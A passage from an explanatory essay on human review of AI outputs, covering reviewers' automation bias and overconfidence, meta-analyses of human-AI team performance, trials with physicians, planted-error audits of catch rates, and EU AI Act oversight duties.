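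Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which Khojah and colleagues use as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. Twenty of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score who found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped. Nor is it known whether extra time helped at the companies where reviews took longer after coding agents were introduced.

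### How people decide how much to check

The evidence that confidence affects checking comes mainly from doctors. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, more confident internists requested fewer additional tests. The Romanian radiology residents rarely changed classifications they had been confident about. Both results are correlations, and participants did not have to decide how many AI outputs to review in either experiment.

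The claim is an inference when applied to managers. At the software company that doubled its output, a growing share of pull requests received only an automated review. The company's records don't show whether managers had estimated how many errors its human reviewers caught, or whether they had too few reviewers.

Reviewers can also underestimate themselves. The anaesthesiology residents who answered questions about brain death, for example, were underconfident. A reviewer who underrates her own checking might check more than she needs to.

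To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the share of errors that reviewers think they catch with the share they do catch. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports most of the data needed for this comparison. The researchers planted problems in code and recorded which ones each reviewer found, how long each reviewer spent, and how confident each was in the finished review. They would only have to ask "What percentage of the problems do you think you found?" instead of asking for a general confidence score.

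When a reviewer overrates herself, the result can be too much checking rather than too little. Suppose each check in the example takes three minutes, so that checking all 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours. The manager expects the reviewer to catch 45 errors, or one for every 67 minutes of checking, but she catches only 30, or one every 100 minutes. If an error that slips through takes 80 minutes to repair later, the manager will approve a review that takes more time than it saves.

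Reviewers who overestimate the share of errors they catch check too little if they stop once they think few enough errors remain. They may check too much if they weigh the effort of checking against the number of errors they expect to catch. In both cases, the output they release contains more errors than they think.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Reviewers usually have the final say, so it matters whether their decisions improve on the AI's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

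Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Person with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the person alone and the AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

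In the 2024 analysis, people did better with AI than without it on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. On tasks where they created something, such as a text, there was a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Reviewing an AI's finished answer is closer to choosing between options, because the reviewer mainly decides whether to accept it.

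The loss briefly seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer analysis makes it less likely that the loss has disappeared, but its estimate of the loss comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, so some of the data may be wrong.

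Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or company. The analyses also cover performance and not beliefs, so they show that people often make poor use of an AI that outperforms them, but not whether they do so because they misjudge their own ability.

### Warnings from other models

Reviewers' doubts are an unreliable guide to where the errors are, so researchers have tried to provide a better one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the study's registry entry, physicians needed at least ten hours of training with ChatGPT or a similar model to qualify.

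A randomly chosen group of physicians also received two aids. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, intended to give them realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and as a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Physicians with the aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true effect could be small. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. Everyone in the group received both aids, so the trial can't show which of them worked.

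The main drawback is that three more models have to assess every recommendation. The method also depends on those models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If they did, the light would be green on a wrong answer, and the physician would have more reason to accept it than without the light. Other models may recognise planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, so the aids could be less effective in practice.

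### Asking doctors to judge the AI

Another approach, which takes less effort, is to ask reviewers whether they think the AI is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 patient histories, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients in the waiting room. Half of the lists included the right diagnosis. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses, and ten of them also had to say whether they thought the right one was on the AI's list.

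The physicians who answered the extra question got 41.5% of the cases right, and the others got 46%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points better with the question to about 13 points worse, so a large benefit is unlikely. Answering the question did not add to the total time, but it used up part of the three minutes.

Their answers show why it didn't help.

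| Right diagnosis | Physician thought it was on the list | Physician thought it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| On the list (100 judgements) | 87 | 13 |
| Missing (100 judgements) | 64 | 36 |

The physicians noticed only 36% of the lists that lacked the right diagnosis. They trusted the list in 151 of 200 judgements, although it contained the right diagnosis in only 100. When asked afterwards to estimate the AI's accuracy, they typically answered 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference was not significant either, but there is no sign that the question made anyone more sceptical.

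A reviewer with these detection rates would also raise mostly false alarms if errors were rarer. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, she would flag 18 of the wrong outputs and about 124 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in eight would be justified. She might soon stop taking her own doubts seriously.

Physicians who correctly judged whether the AI's list included the right diagnosis were more often right in their own diagnosis than those who misjudged it (54.5% compared with 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues still found a strong link after adjusting for how common the disease was and how typical its symptoms were. But a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list, so the link doesn't show that better judgement of the AI would lead to better diagnoses.

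Another simple measure is to remind doctors that they are responsible for the decision. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 hospital doctors in China. The researchers told one group that they alone were responsible for the diagnosis and another that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. A third group saw reminders whenever their judgement differed from the AI's, and a fourth received no message about responsibility. The researchers measured the doctors' accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. The experiment ended in January 2026, but the register lists no results.

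### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that answer, and any later change is on record. The trials with doctors give little reason to expect this alone to prevent errors. In one trial, physicians who had answered first still gave up right answers when CORA's answer contradicted theirs. In the other, physicians who answered before consulting GPT-4 did worse than those who saw its analysis first. But neither trial properly tested whether answering first prevents errors, because Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors.

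The time it takes to form a judgment before seeing the AI's output depends on the work. A radiologist can note her own reading of an X-ray in a minute or two. A developer who had to write the code before seeing the AI's version would lose all the time the AI was supposed to save. A quicker option is to write down what the code should do, or write the tests, before reading it. Fourteen participants in the eye-tracking experiment already did something similar, using the prompt shown with the labelled code either as background or as a requirement to check the code against.

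Managers can also divide the work, so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In 2024, they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

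### Feedback on results

Reviewers can't learn from errors that nobody tells them about. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they worked. A typical experiment consisted of 30 tasks in one session, with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

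The table compares people working with AI with the better of the two alone, as before.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. Explanations may help people only once they have learned which ones to believe. This would fit the finding in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) that explanations add little on average to the benefit of the AI's advice.

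Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, and those that gave it may have used easier tasks or better explanations. Feedback is also hard to provide when mistakes take a long time to discover. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer, and a security hole may never be found unless someone exploits it.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

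Managers can get feedback sooner by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a manager adds 20 wrong outputs to the 1,000 in the example, and the reviewer catches 12, for an estimated catch rate of 60%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 81%, but it still excludes the 90% the reviewer believed she caught.

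The manager can then estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors and also found 30 real ones, there were probably about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors, so about 20 are left. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. At three minutes each, the 20 extra outputs add an hour of checking to the original 50. Somebody also has to invent realistic errors and make sure none of them reaches a user.

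*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) applies the method to AI reviewers. The researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code, such as confusing degrees with radians, and added 69 changes without defects. Their full set of checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. One AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defective changes, but two of those rejections were for something other than the planted defect. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most defect-free changes. A test of human reviewers would also need to include defect-free work and check that each objection matches the planted error, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would appear to catch every error.

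Planted errors can also serve as practice. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory C course whose AI assistant added a small bug whenever its code would otherwise have been correct. The students knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes. They edited the code themselves more often, and succeeded on the next attempt more often, after a planted bug than after their own prompt had led to faulty code. However, they could run tests that showed the code was failing, so the results show how students repair a bug they know about, but not whether they would have noticed it without the tests.

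### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, companies that sell these systems must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027, for other high-risk systems. Ordinary coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

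Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, even trained physicians did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch, so a company could inform its reviewers about automation bias without finding out how many errors they miss.

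### When imperfect review is worth having

The obvious reply to all this is that a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is better than none. In the example she removes 30 of the 50 errors, and her mistaken belief that she removes 45 doesn't make those 30 any less valuable. The reply is right if she rarely damages outputs that were correct. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those she corrects, and *r* the share of right outputs she changes to wrong ones, review reduces the number of errors only when

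*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 60%, *r* has to stay below about 3.2%. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A reviewer who was useful with an older model can therefore do harm with a better one, even if she works as before.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study would fail this test as reviewers of CORA's answers, because they removed 31 errors and introduced 67.

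Whether people improve on the AI depends largely on which is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that when people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks.

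| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a maintainer who reviews AI-written code in her own project is a better safeguard than a contractor who has never seen the project, even if both feel equally sure.

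Averages of this kind treat all errors alike. A reviewer who spoils 40 harmless outputs may still be worth having if one of the 30 errors she catches would have deleted a hospital's patient records. She can also avoid most of the spoiling by sending doubtful outputs to a colleague or running a test before changing them, though this takes more time per output. For a manager, the useful comparison is often between review and other uses of the same 50 hours, such as writing automatic tests. The manager needs the reviewer's measured catch rate for this, because her own estimate of it would make review look 50% more effective than it is.
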